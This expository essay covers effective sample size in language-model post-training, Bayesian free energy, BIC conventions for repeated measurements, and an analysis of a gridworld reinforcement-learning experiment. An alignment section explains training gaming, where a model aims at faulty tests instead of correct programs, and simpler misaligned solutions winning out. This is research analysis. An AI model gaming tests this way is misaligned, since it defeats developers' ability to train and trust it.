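# Effective sample size in reinforcement learning and preference fine-tuning

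## How loss and complexity are weighed, and what n does

The effective sample size of a body of data is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. If ten people each answer a survey a hundred times, their thousand responses have a far smaller effective sample size than single responses from a thousand people. This matters in machine learning because, by a result in Bayesian statistics, the sample size n determines how much extra complexity a better fit to the data can justify. Nobody has settled what n counts in the later stages of training a language model.

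Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns to answer questions and carry out tasks. One kind of post-training, preference fine-tuning, uses preference comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and judges which is better. Developers can train the language model on these comparisons directly, or they can first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Another kind, reinforcement learning with checked answers, uses a program instead of judges. The model attempts a maths problem with a known solution or a programming task with tests, and the program checks the result. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a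 wrong one 0.

An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from prompt to reward. Many methods sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compare them. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely.

Suppose a modest run uses 1,000 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and typically 2,000 tokens per rollout. Its nominal n, the raw count, is 1,000 if one counts prompts, 16,000 if one counts episodes, and 32 million if one counts tokens. The larger counts are hard to treat as counts of independent observations, because the 16 rollouts in a group answer the same question and the 2,000 tokens in a rollout share one reward. Still, a second rollout on the same prompt should add some information.

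### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a spread of weight over all possible settings of a model's parameters, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data to get the posterior. After n observations, the learner has multiplied each setting's weight by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss per observation (minus the log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened). The free energy F of a region of parameters is minus the log of the total weight in that region after reweighting, so the posterior favours regions with lower free energy. This leaves out a constant that is the same for every region and so does not affect comparisons.

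The sum is hopeless to compute for a network of any size, but for large n it has a simple approximate form, which Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states as

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the best point in the region and the logarithm is natural. The linear term, nL, is the total misfit. The logarithmic term charges for complexity, and λ sets the rate. In what statisticians call a regular model, where every change of parameters changes the predictions, λ is half the number of parameters. The formula is then the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to choose between models.

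In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor*, Liam Carroll compares three models fitted to 61 noisy points from a parabola. The average loss is 0.9668 for a straight line, 0.9283 for a quadratic and 0.9280 for a cubic. Going from the line to the quadratic lowers the linear term, which is n times the average loss, by 61 × 0.0385, or about 2.35. The extra parameter raises the complexity term by ½ log 61, or about 2.06, so the quadratic is narrowly preferred. Going from the quadratic to the cubic lowers the linear term by only another 0.02 and raises the complexity term by another 2.06, so the quadratic is still preferred. With 40 points and the same average losses, the line would be preferred to the quadratic, because the linear term would fall by only 1.54 while the complexity term would rise by 1.84.

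Neural networks are not regular. One can change many of their parameters, singly or in combination, without changing the output, so the number of parameters overstates the complexity. The overstatement also differs between solutions in the same network, which is a further problem for the classical formula. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines λ, the local learning coefficient, separately at each minimum of the loss. It considers the parameter settings around the minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

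In a model with one parameter w, if the loss near its minimum is w², the settings within ε of the minimum loss run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2, ten times as wide. This ratio grows as the tolerance shrinks, so a flatter minimum has relatively more nearly perfect settings. Lau and colleagues also explain λ in terms of description length, where halving the permitted error requires about λ more bits to specify the parameters.

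The weight of a valley depends on n through the tolerance. Since n observations are barely enough to distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n, the weight is roughly the volume of settings in the valley whose loss is within 1/n of its minimum loss. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. For the loss w², the integral can be done exactly and gives a weight of √(π/n), whose negative logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant of about −0.57.

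Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gave Filan a rule of thumb for larger models in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. A ten-parameter solution has λ = 5 if it uses all ten directions and λ = 4 if it leaves two free.

For real networks, λ has to be measured. Lau and colleagues move the parameters at random near a trained solution, average the resulting rise in loss and multiply it by n/log n. They ran versions of this on networks of up to 100 million parameters. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to solutions with lower λ, even though most of the training losses were close to zero. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also treats λ as a measure that can distinguish models with similar training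 losses. λ depends on the solution and the data distribution, so an architecture has no single value of λ.

Watanabe's theorem also requires the n observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and post-training violates this condition. Statisticians faced the same lack of independence when they measured patients repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, the distribution also changes, because the model being trained generates its own data.

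### The critical sample size

Put two solutions side by side. Solution A is simpler, and solution B has the lower loss. Write δ for the loss gap, the amount by which A's average loss exceeds B's, and δλ (one symbol) for the amount by which B's λ exceeds A's. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

F(A) − F(B) ≈ nδ − δλ log n

While this is negative the posterior favours A. Since n grows faster than log n, the linear term eventually overtakes the logarithmic one however small δ is, and the posterior moves to B. The switch comes at the critical sample size n*, where the two terms are equal:

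n* / log n* = δλ / δ

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the formula for rewards, under conditions on the task, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, so the same algebra works with a reward gap in place of a loss gap. The equation has no solution in elementary functions, but a few rounds of trial and error on a calculator will solve it. The last column below shows the gap that produces each ratio if B's λ exceeds A's by 100, a figure chosen only for illustration.

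| δλ/δ | Critical sample size n* | Gap δ, if δλ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 9,100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | about 117,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | about 1.4 million | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | about 16.6 million | 0.0001 |

When the gap is ten times smaller, the switch takes a little more than ten times the data. The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on free energy. In the second row, the two solutions have equal weight at about 117,000 observations, and one per cent more data raises the odds in favour of B to over 40,000 to 1. Elliott and colleagues call such sudden shifts Bayesian phase transitions.

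The table's figures are less precise than they look. The equation fails in a toy example from Carroll's essay, where a one-parameter loss has two valleys, a quadratic one with λ = 1/2 and a flatter, quartic one with λ = 1/4, whose floor is 0.1 higher. The ratio δλ/δ is 2.5, but n/log n never falls below about 2.72, so the equation has no solution and implies that the more accurate valley is preferred at every n. Direct numerical integration shows that the flatter valley is preferred until n is about 17. The discrepancy arises because the formula drops constants that depend on the valleys' widths, and the flatter valley is also wider to begin with. Including the approximate widths gives a predicted switch near 18. Such constants matter less when n and δλ are large. Elliott and colleagues, who also drop them, say that whether this is reasonable is an empirical question and that a different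 prior could delay or remove a switch. This is a concern in post-training, where the starting point is a pretrained model already strongly biased towards some solutions.

A more damaging objection concerns λ itself. *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* studies a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, whose task is to output zero for every input. The measured λ started far below its theoretical value and rose roughly as the square of log n. By the essay's estimate, it would reach the theoretical value only with far more data than any real training run uses. Readers, and Watanabe by email, pointed out that the essay's theoretical value was wrong. The author accepted the correction but kept the main point. One reader also objected that the argument depends on λ growing with the network's width, which does not happen in a purely linear network.

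If the measured λ does drift like this, multiplying it by log n overstates the complexity penalty. λ is the slope of free energy against log n, and if that slope grows as the square of log n, the total penalty is only a third of the final slope times log n. If both solutions behaved this way, the true switch would come at somewhat under a third of the n in the table. That error is tolerable when the table's rows are a factor of ten apart, but it means n* doesn't give the exact point at which a model switches solutions.

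Training also may not resemble Bayesian updating at all. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts one set of parameters step by step and never computes a posterior. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that there was no rigorous justification for applying predictions about growing samples to continued training, and that the relevance of these phase transitions to very large models was unclear. Elliott and colleagues still listed the relationship between training and Bayesian updating as an open problem in 2026. The formula therefore offers a hypothesis about which solutions training favors, and experiments have to test it.

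### Changing the unit

The linear term is nδ, so δ must be the gap per unit counted by n. If each episode contains T tokens, counting the data in tokens instead of episodes changes n to nT and δ to δ/T, because the same total gap is spread over T times as many units. The linear term is then (nT)(δ/T), which is still nδ. Only the logarithmic term changes, from log n to log n + log T.

In the second row of the table, δλ = 100 and the gap is 0.01 per episode. Suppose each episode is 1,000 tokens long. If n is the number of episodes, the switch comes at about 117,000 episodes. If n is the number of tokens, the gap is 0.00001 per token and the switch comes at about 191 million tokens, or 191,000 episodes, which is about 1.6 times as many.

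Even that difference comes from the approximation. Renaming the units leaves the product nL unchanged at every setting of the parameters, so it cannot change the posterior. The constant that the formula drops changes by exactly enough to cancel the extra λ log T. Ignoring constants introduces an error of a factor of 1.6, which is small for most purposes.

Mixing the units gives the wrong answer. Someone who keeps the per-episode gap of 0.01 but counts n in tokens will find the switch at 117,000 tokens, which is only 117 episodes. This mistake multiplies the linear term by the number of tokens per episode, which is 1,000 here and often far higher for reasoning models. It is easy to make because developers commonly report reward per episode and run size in tokens.

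Using consistent units does not determine the effective sample size. If 16 rollouts on one prompt carry as much information as four independent ones, the linear term should be a quarter of what the nominal count gives, and changing units will not correct this. Rewards also lack the natural scale of a loss. The loss in Watanabe's formula is a log probability, so its size has a fixed meaning, but a developer who awards 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1 multiplies δ by ten without adding any data. Using a reward gap in the formula therefore requires first deciding how much weight to give a point of reward.

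### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want it to do, and most methods for this work by shaping the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free energy formula to argue that training can fail to produce the right behaviour even when the data specify it perfectly. Suppose the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. It may also be complicated, because human values involve contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that gets most training cases right could have a slightly higher loss and a much lower λ. Below the critical sample size, the posterior favours the shortcut, so a developer who stops there gets a simplified version of the behaviour the data specified.

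Elliott and colleagues give an example from preference fine-tuning. A reward model may learn the rule that longer answers are better. This rule is far simpler than a representation of quality and does nearly as well on the comparisons. Training then rewards the language model for following it.

As evidence that gradient descent can behave this way, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on regression problems. The networks first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, as a posterior would as n grew. However, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. The formula does not imply that a simpler solution is worse, so the argument needs the separate premise that aligned behaviour is more complex than its rivals. Pepin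 Lehalleur and colleagues support that premise with general considerations about human values, but do not measure λ for an aligned and a misaligned model. They also note that reinforcement learning needs further theory because the model helps produce its own data.

On this argument, more data is a protection, because a large enough n shifts the posterior to what the training signal specifies. This helps only if the signal specifies the right thing. Graders make mistakes, and a model can exploit them by training gaming, which means behaving well in training because it understands and aims at what the training process rewards. For example, suppose a model learns to program from tasks with automatic tests. On most tasks, passing the tests requires a correct program, so a model that aims at correct programs earns the same reward as one that aims at passing. But if the test is faulty on one task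 in a hundred, so that a correct program fails and a program written to suit the test passes, aiming at the test earns about 0.01 more reward per episode on average.

If the training-gaming solution is also the more complex one, for example because it has to represent the grader as well as the task, it is in the same position as solution B. Its complexity counts against it at small n, and its slightly lower loss matters more as n grows. If it is the simpler one, the formula favours it at every n. Nobody has measured the difference in λ for such a pair, but with the illustrative value of 100, the switch to the more complex solution would come at about 117,000 episodes. A run of 200,000 episodes would be well past that point if the episodes were independent, but well short of it if they carried only as much information as 20,000 independent ones.

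## Patients measured repeatedly: how statisticians chose n

Suppose doctors measure the blood pressure of 100 patients 16 times each, and a statistician uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide which variables to include in a model of the results. The BIC is the free energy formula with λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters, so its complexity penalty is (d/2) log n. If n is the number of patients, the penalty for each extra parameter is ½ log 100, or 2.30. If n is the number of measurements, the penalty is ½ log 1,600, or 3.69. A parameter that raises the log-likelihood (the log of the probability that the model assigns to the data) by 3 is therefore worth including if n is 100 but not if n is 1,600.

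Software companies have made this choice differently. *Bayesian information criterion for longitudinal and clustered data* (Jones, 2011) reported that SAS counted all the measurements if a model treated them as independent, but only the patients if the model allowed for correlation. Stata counts measurements by default. Stata's *IC note* calls the choice "a deep question". It advises counting patients if each patient's measurements must be identical, and probably using a number between the count of patients and the count of measurements if the measurements are merely correlated. It also warns that the number of rows in a data file can be arbitrary. In survival data, a patient's follow-up can be recorded in one row or two without changing any other statistic.

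### Where the n in the penalty comes from

The penalty reflects how much the peak of the likelihood narrows as data accumulate. Fisher information measures the curvature of the log-likelihood at that peak. Independent observations each add the same amount of information on average, so n of them narrow the peak by a factor of √n in each of d directions. The peak's volume therefore shrinks by a factor of n^(d/2), and the penalty is the logarithm of that factor, (d/2) log n.

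Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, drew a general rule from this derivation. The value of n should be the one for which the total information in the data is closest to n times the information in one observation. If a researcher has merged people with identical characteristics into one row, n is still the number of people. If a survey's design is less efficient than simple random sampling, n should be smaller than the number of respondents. For models with several indicators per person, Raftery had earlier used the number of people times the number of indicators as n, but in this paper he recommended using the number of people alone.

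Choosing n is harder in medical studies that wait for an event, such as a stroke, because most participants may not have had one when the study closes. Statisticians call these cases censored, because they know only that the event had not happened by then. Volinsky and Raftery (2000), in *Bayesian Information Criterion for Censored Survival Models*, proposed setting n to the number of events instead of the number of participants. In a simple model this brought the BIC closer to the exact Bayesian answer, and in data from the Cardiovascular Health Study it improved predictions of stroke risk.

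Observations that carry almost no information can substantially distort a comparison. In a deliberately extreme simulated example, Castellanos, García-Donato and Cabras (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Variable Selection with Censored Data*, took six patients with observed survival times and added 24 whose follow-up ended almost immediately. An ordinary regression gave the same results with or without the 24, but a Bayesian analysis with a standard prior, which treats all patients as equally informative, gave different ones. Two of the variables that affected survival had probabilities of 0.86 and 0.90 of belonging in the model with six patients, but only 0.44 and 0.51 with all 30. A prior that allowed for the censoring restored these to 0.85 and 0.88. The R package flexsurv, used for survival analysis, lets users choose whether censored cases count toward the sample size, because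 there is no "official" definition of it.

### What 16 correlated measurements are worth

For repeated measurements, a short calculation gives the effective sample size. Take m measurements of the same quantity, each with variance σ², where every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², which makes

mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. An average of k independent measurements has variance σ²/k. The two averages are equally precise when

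k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For m = 16, the measurements are worth 16 independent ones if ρ = 0, about 1.9 if ρ = 0.5, and one if ρ = 1. More measurements on the same patient soon add little, because k cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand measurements are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Berger (2012) pointed out in *Lecture 7* that negative correlation can make the effective sample size larger than the actual one, because the errors partly cancel.

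Jones derived the same formula from Fisher information and extended it to other patterns of correlation. If the correlation fades with time, so that neighbouring measurements have correlation 0.5, those two steps apart 0.25, and so on, 16 measurements are worth 1 + 15 × (0.5/1.5), or six independent ones. The effective sample size has no ceiling in this case, because further measurements of the same patient keep adding information.

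In the blood pressure example, if ρ = 0.5 for every pair of measurements from the same patient, the 1,600 measurements are equivalent to about 188 independent ones. Jones uses 188 as n in the penalty, which becomes ½ log 188, or 2.62, per parameter. The likelihood needs no correction because Jones computes it from a model that already includes the correlation.

One data set can have several effective sample sizes. Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi (2014), in *The Effective Sample Size*, proposed a definition for linear models that can give a different value for each parameter. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)*, explain why one number is not enough. If a model gives each of the 100 patients a separate average, each average has a sample size of 16, because only that patient's 16 measurements carry information about it. The spread of the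 measurement errors, which the model assumes is the same for everyone, has a sample size of about 1,600. Delattre, Lavielle and Poursat (2014), in *A note on BIC in mixed-effects models*, also rejected a single n. According to *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022), their version counts patients for effects that vary from patient to patient and measurements for effects that are the same for all.

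The penalty depends on log n, so these choices usually change it only modestly. Bayarri and colleagues describe a counterexample by Findley in which the choice matters however much data there is. The i-th observation equals θ/√i plus noise of variance 1, and the question is whether θ is zero. The i-th observation carries only 1/i as much information as the first, so a million observations together carry only about 14 times as much as the first alone. The evidence for a nonzero θ grows as ½θ² log n, while the usual penalty is ½ log n. If θ is between 0 and 1, the BIC therefore ends up selecting θ = 0, and more data doesn't correct the error. With the effective sample size, which is roughly log n, the penalty grows only as ½ log(log n), and the criterion eventually selects the right model.

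Statisticians have no settled definition of effective sample size outside linear models. Bayarri and colleagues suggest dividing the square of the total information by the sum of the squared contributions to it, a ratio that developers also use when they reweight rollouts from an older version of a model. They offer it only as a starting point because it disagrees with their own formula in some linear models. Neural networks are not linear, so this literature has no formula for them.

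### Expected pressure, noise and overconfidence

To choose between solutions A and B, a learner sums A's loss minus B's loss over all n observations. The average difference is δ. From here on, σ is the standard deviation of the difference on one observation, and ρ is the correlation between the differences on two observations from the same cluster, such as two measurements of one patient or two rollouts in a group.

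Correlation doesn't change the expected total, which is still nδ, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent. So training that adds up losses without modelling their correlation pushes towards B as hard, on average, as it would with n independent observations.

By the calculation above, the noise in the total has standard deviation σ√(n × design effect). This grows like √n, so it can exceed the complexity term, which grows only like log n. The learner's choice between A and B may then depend mainly on which observations happened to be in its data.

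A learner that assumes independence will also be overconfident when measurements are correlated. If one measurement favours B by 2 to 1 and 15 others are exact copies of it, the correct odds are still 2 to 1, but a learner that multiplies the odds from all 16 gets 65,536 to 1. If the 16 measurements are instead normally distributed with ρ = 0.5, and favour B by 2 to 1 on average, the correct odds are about 3.7 to 1.

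Whether correlation delays the switch from A to B thus depends on the learner. The earlier run had 200,000 episodes, equivalent to 20,000 independent ones, with a gap of 0.01 and a complexity difference of 100. A learner that models the correlation has a linear term of roughly 200 and a complexity term of 100 × log 20,000, or 990, so it selects A. A learner that assumes independence has a linear term of 2,000 on average and a complexity term of 1,221, so it selects B. Ordinary gradient training is probably closer to the second learner, since its updates add up rewards without estimating how correlated they are. If so, the average pressure on the model depends on the nominal n, even though the effective sample size determines how much certainty the data justify.

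### The noise threshold

B's advantage stands out from the noise when the expected total, nδ, exceeds the standard deviation of the total. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

n > design effect × σ²/δ²

If the total is roughly normal, B has the lower total loss in about 84% of possible data sets at exactly this n, and in about 98% with four times as much data.

The table compares this noise threshold with the critical sample size n*, which comes from complexity alone. Its values are for a complexity difference of 100 and σ = 0.5. The last column uses the design effect of 8.5 for 16 observations per cluster and ρ = 0.5.

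| Gap δ | Critical sample size n* | Noise threshold, independent data | Noise threshold, design effect 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 9,100 | 25 | about 210 |
| 0.01 | about 117,000 | 2,500 | about 21,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1.4 million | 250,000 | about 2.1 million |
| 0.0001 | about 16.6 million | 25 million | about 210 million |

If σ stays the same, making the gap ten times smaller raises n* a little more than tenfold and the noise threshold a hundredfold. The main obstacle to B is complexity when the gap is large and noise when it is small. In the third row, the complexity term at n* is about 1,420, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 600 with independent data and 1,730 with the design effect.

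Even where n* is well above the noise threshold, noise makes the timing of the switch uncertain. In the second row, 1% more data at n* shifts the log odds towards B by about 11 on average, but with independent data the noise has a standard deviation of about 170. The switch in a particular run could therefore easily come 16% earlier or later than n*. With the design effect, that margin grows to almost half of n*.

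Raftery's treatment of the BIC includes a simpler case in which one test covers both complexity and noise. The BIC favors adding a parameter to a regular model only if t² exceeds log n, where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With 100 cases t must be above 2.15, and with 100,000 it must be above 3.39, so an effect that passes is also well above the noise. But the standard error has to account for correlation. Leaving out a design effect of 8.5 makes it too small by a factor of 2.9, so an apparent t of 3.39 is really about 1.2. Two distant solutions in a neural network lack this protection, because σ and δ can vary separately.

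### Differences, not raw rewards

The σ and ρ in these formulas are the spread and correlation of the difference between the two solutions. Developers could easily use the spread and correlation of raw rewards by mistake, because those are easy to measure.

In the earlier programming example, aiming at the tests instead of at correct programs adds 1 to the reward on the one task in a hundred that has a faulty test, and makes no difference on the rest. If the learner can score both solutions on the same tasks, the difference in reward has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The noise threshold is then only 99 independent tasks, about as many as it takes to meet one faulty test. Using the standard deviation of the raw reward instead, which is 0.5 if half of all attempts pass, would put the threshold at 2,500. If the learner has to compare attempts at separate tasks, chance variation no longer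 cancels, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to about 0.7 and the threshold to about 5,000.

The correlation between attempts at the same task can differ just as much between the raw rewards and the difference. Whether a test is faulty depends on the task, so the difference is the same on every attempt at that task. For this comparison ρ is 1, and 16 attempts at one task give no more information than one, even if the raw rewards are only moderately correlated. The difference can also be less correlated than the raw rewards. Variation in task difficulty makes raw rewards on the same task correlated, but difficulty that affects both solutions equally cancels out in the difference. If B's advantage comes from avoiding random slips that are equally likely on any attempt, ρ is close to 0 and the 16 attempts give nearly as much information as 16 independent ones.

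For a rare, all-or-nothing advantage like the faulty test, σ² is roughly δ, so the noise threshold is about 1/δ tasks. With 16 attempts per task, the threshold is about 1,600 episodes for a gap of 0.01 and 160,000 for a gap of 0.0001. Both are far below n* in the table, so if training gaming were the more complex solution by 100, complexity would delay it much longer than noise would.

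## A gridworld agent, with n counted in trajectories

Elliott and colleagues extended Watanabe's formula from fixed data to data that the learner generates. They tested the extended formula's predictions on a small agent that moves from square to square in a gridworld. They counted n in trajectories, where a trajectory is the complete record of states and actions in one episode.

Here n is the number of whole trajectories, because an agent learns by observing the consequences of its actions. Single moves would make poor samples, since each move starts where the last one ended and only the move that reaches the goal earns a reward in this environment.

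### From loss to regret

The agent is a mouse and the goal is a piece of cheese. If the mouse reaches the cheese on move T, it earns 0.98^(T − 1), so a quick route earns more. If it never gets there, it earns nothing. The regret of a trajectory is the best expected return from its starting position minus the return it actually earned. A mouse that starts ten squares from the cheese can earn 0.98^9, or 0.834. If it takes 20 moves, it earns 0.681 and its regret is 0.153. If it never arrives, its regret is 0.834. The average regret of a policy, G, takes the place of the average loss. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation.)

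The baseline has to depend on the starting position because the proof requires that regret is never negative. In the main experiment, the best possible policy earns 0.864 on average. If that were the baseline for every episode, a mouse that started next to the cheese and earned 1 would have a regret of −0.136.

To get from regret to a posterior, Elliott and colleagues borrow a convention from control theory that makes probability proportional to e^(−cost). The likelihood of n independent trajectories with average regret G_n is then e^(−nG_n). Multiplying by the prior gives what they call the generalized posterior:

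posterior weight ∝ prior weight × exp(−nG_n)

The agent's policy at the time generated each trajectory, and a different policy might have produced it more or less often. To judge a candidate policy, the formula therefore multiplies each trajectory's regret by the trajectory's probability under the candidate, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If the old policy moved up three times, each with probability 0.5, and the candidate would do so with probability 0.25 each time, the regret counts for one eighth. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the ratio depends only on the action probabilities. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but the weights can make it very noisy.

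### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the trajectories are independent, given the policies that produced them. In training, each batch of trajectories helps determine the next policy, so chance outcomes early on can affect later data. The theorem doesn't model this feedback. Its proof also assumes that the policies converge to a limit that is not optimal.

A second assumption is that no trajectory the agent could produce earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, as in the grid. It fails for a slot machine that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The best expected return is 1, so a winning pull has a regret of −9.

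A language model that answers maths problems meets this standard fairly well. Adding a token to a text is deterministic, and if a program always gives the same answer the same mark, no attempt can score higher than the best possible one. A judge whose marks vary at random would break the assumption. A problem set too hard for the network to solve completely might also break it, because no setting of the network's weights would then give an optimal policy.

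For policies stuck at a local optimum, the theorem needs a further condition on the variance of the weighted regrets, and Elliott and colleagues say it must be verified. The condition matters for their experiment because the interesting comparisons are between an optimal policy and suboptimal ones.

### The mouse and the cheese

The grid is 13 × 13 squares, including a wall around the edge, which leaves 121 squares for the mouse and the cheese. A network with 15 convolutional layers takes the grid as an image and outputs the probabilities of the four possible moves. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow them. Each training step used a batch of 9,600 trajectories of up to 64 moves.

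In a fixed share of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest its position was random. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent learns to go to the corner, and it still goes there when someone puts the cheese elsewhere. If the position is always random, the agent has no reason to favour the corner. At intermediate mixtures, Elliott and colleagues found that the agent stayed with one policy for a long time and then switched quickly to another. They studied complexity most closely in 25 runs with random positions in 60% of episodes, which typically passed through three policies:

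- The *up-or-left policy* moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the mouse and the cheese are.
- The *corner policy* takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way.
- The *cheese policy* goes straight to the cheese.

The mean estimate of λ was 28 for the up-or-left policy (standard deviation 6), 126 for the corner policy (47) and 329 for the cheese policy (85). Each time the agent switched policy, regret fell sharply and λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts for a move from a simple solution to a more accurate one. The total size of the network's weights rose steadily, so λ did not just reflect the size of the weights. λ also drifted down during the cheese phase, although the agent's behaviour barely changed. Elliott and colleagues' explanation is that training found simpler representations of the same policy.

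If a developer had wanted a cheese-seeking agent but stopped training in the corner phase, the agent would usually have ignored cheese outside the corner. Elliott and colleagues use this as an example of a simpler, misaligned policy screening off the intended one.

### When the switches should have come

The experiment supports the predicted direction of change, but testing the predicted timing requires a calculation that the paper does not contain. Elliott and colleagues plot regret without listing its value for each policy, but we can calculate these values from the policies' definitions. The values below assume that the agent follows each policy exactly, although the real network only approximates them.

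With the cheese in the corner, the corner and cheese policies both earn 0.836 on average, and the up-or-left policy earns 0.768 because some of its moves run into walls. With the cheese in a random position, the cheese policy earns 0.882, the corner policy earns 0.260 because it reaches the cheese in 29% of these episodes, and the up-or-left policy earns 0.073. If the cheese is in the corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the other 60%, the average returns are 0.864 for the cheese policy, 0.490 for the corner policy and 0.351 for the up-or-left policy. Their regrets are therefore 0, 0.373 and 0.513.

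Putting these into n*/log n* = δλ/δ gives:

| Switch | Regret gap δ | Difference in λ | Predicted n* | Trajectories seen at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left to corner | 0.139 | 98 | about 6,100 | about 9.5 million |
| Corner to cheese | 0.373 | 203 | about 4,600 | more than 19 million |
| Up-or-left straight to cheese | 0.513 | 300 | about 5,000 | – |

The last column sets n equal to the batch size times the number of steps, which is how the paper matches training to the theory. Elliott and colleagues fitted a rule for the timing of the first switch, which gives about step 990 in this setting. In the run they illustrate, the agent had not yet reached the cheese policy at step 2,000. A full run had 8,138 steps, or 78 million trajectories.

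So the formula predicts that every switch will happen within the first batch of 9,600 trajectories. The first switch took about 1,500 times as many trajectories as predicted, and the second took more than 4,000 times as many.

Errors in λ cannot account for this. To put the first switch at 9.5 million trajectories, the difference in λ would have to be about 82,000 instead of 98. The network has roughly 197,000 parameters, and λ can't exceed half of that, so the corner policy would have to be nearly as complex as the network allows. Noise in the returns doesn't explain it either. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.139 should be detectable after a few dozen trajectories, ignoring the extra noise from reweighting old data.

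The predicted order is also wrong. The up-or-left policy has the lowest free energy up to about 5,000 trajectories and the cheese policy has the lowest after that, so the corner policy is never predicted. Yet the agent went through all three policies in 23 of the 25 runs. Counting n differently would not fix this. If a trajectory counted as a thousandth of an observation, the predicted switch would come later, but the corner policy would still not have the lowest free energy at any n.

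The corner policy is favored at some n only if the first switch adds less complexity per unit of regret saved than the second. By the figures above, the ratio is about 700 for the first switch and 540 for the second, so this condition fails. Elliott and colleagues compared the same two ratios in 23 runs to check that λ is not just a linear function of regret. They used the agents' actual returns and found a clear difference in the same direction, so the result is probably not due to chance variation between runs or to the assumption that the agent follows each policy exactly. The estimates of λ may still be biased. Since λ declines during the cheese phase, it was presumably higher when the agent first arrived there, and a value above about 390 instead of 329 would satisfy the condition.

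The formula does better at predicting when the agent skips the corner policy. As random positions become more common, going to the corner pays less. If the estimates of λ stay the same, the corner policy should have a turn only when fewer than about 37% of positions are random. The real agent did begin to skip it as the share rose, but only at about 70%. (With a discount factor of 0.99 in place of 0.98, which penalises delay less, it always skipped the corner policy at both 60% and 70%.)

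The timing of the first switch, however, did not change as predicted. Raising the share of random positions from 40% to 60% increases the regret gap between the up-or-left and corner policies from 0.115 to 0.139. This should have made the switch come about a fifth earlier, but it came about 16% later under the fitted rule. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 should have delayed the switch by about 5%, but the delay under the same rule was about 75%.

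### What gradient descent does differently

The relationship between the posterior and gradient descent is still an open problem, so Elliott and colleagues adopt a hypothesis from earlier work on supervised learning that each sudden transition in training has a corresponding switch in the posterior. This is weaker than a claim about timing, and their results are compatible with it if one compares the policies in pairs. The corner policy does overtake the up-or-left policy at some n, although the cheese policy has already overtaken both.

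The posterior keeps every trajectory and reweights it for each candidate policy, whereas REINFORCE uses each batch for one small update and then discards it. After 990 steps, 9.5 million trajectories have influenced the network, but each did so only through the direction of a single step.

The size of that step depends on the learning rate, which has no counterpart in the posterior. Halving the learning rate would roughly double the number of steps needed to change the policy by the same amount, without changing the information each trajectory contains about the environment. Similarly, once a batch is large enough to give a reliable update direction, doubling it uses twice as many trajectories for almost the same update. If we counted n as batch size times steps, we would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned twice as much.

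Conversely, the scale of the reward changes δ, and so n*, but hardly affects this agent. Elliott and colleagues trained the network with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying all the rewards by ten would leave the updates almost unchanged. The paper also defines a version of the posterior with a temperature, a constant that multiplies n. A value of about 1/1,500 would make the predicted first switch match the observed one, but nothing in the theory determines that value, and it would not fit the second switch.

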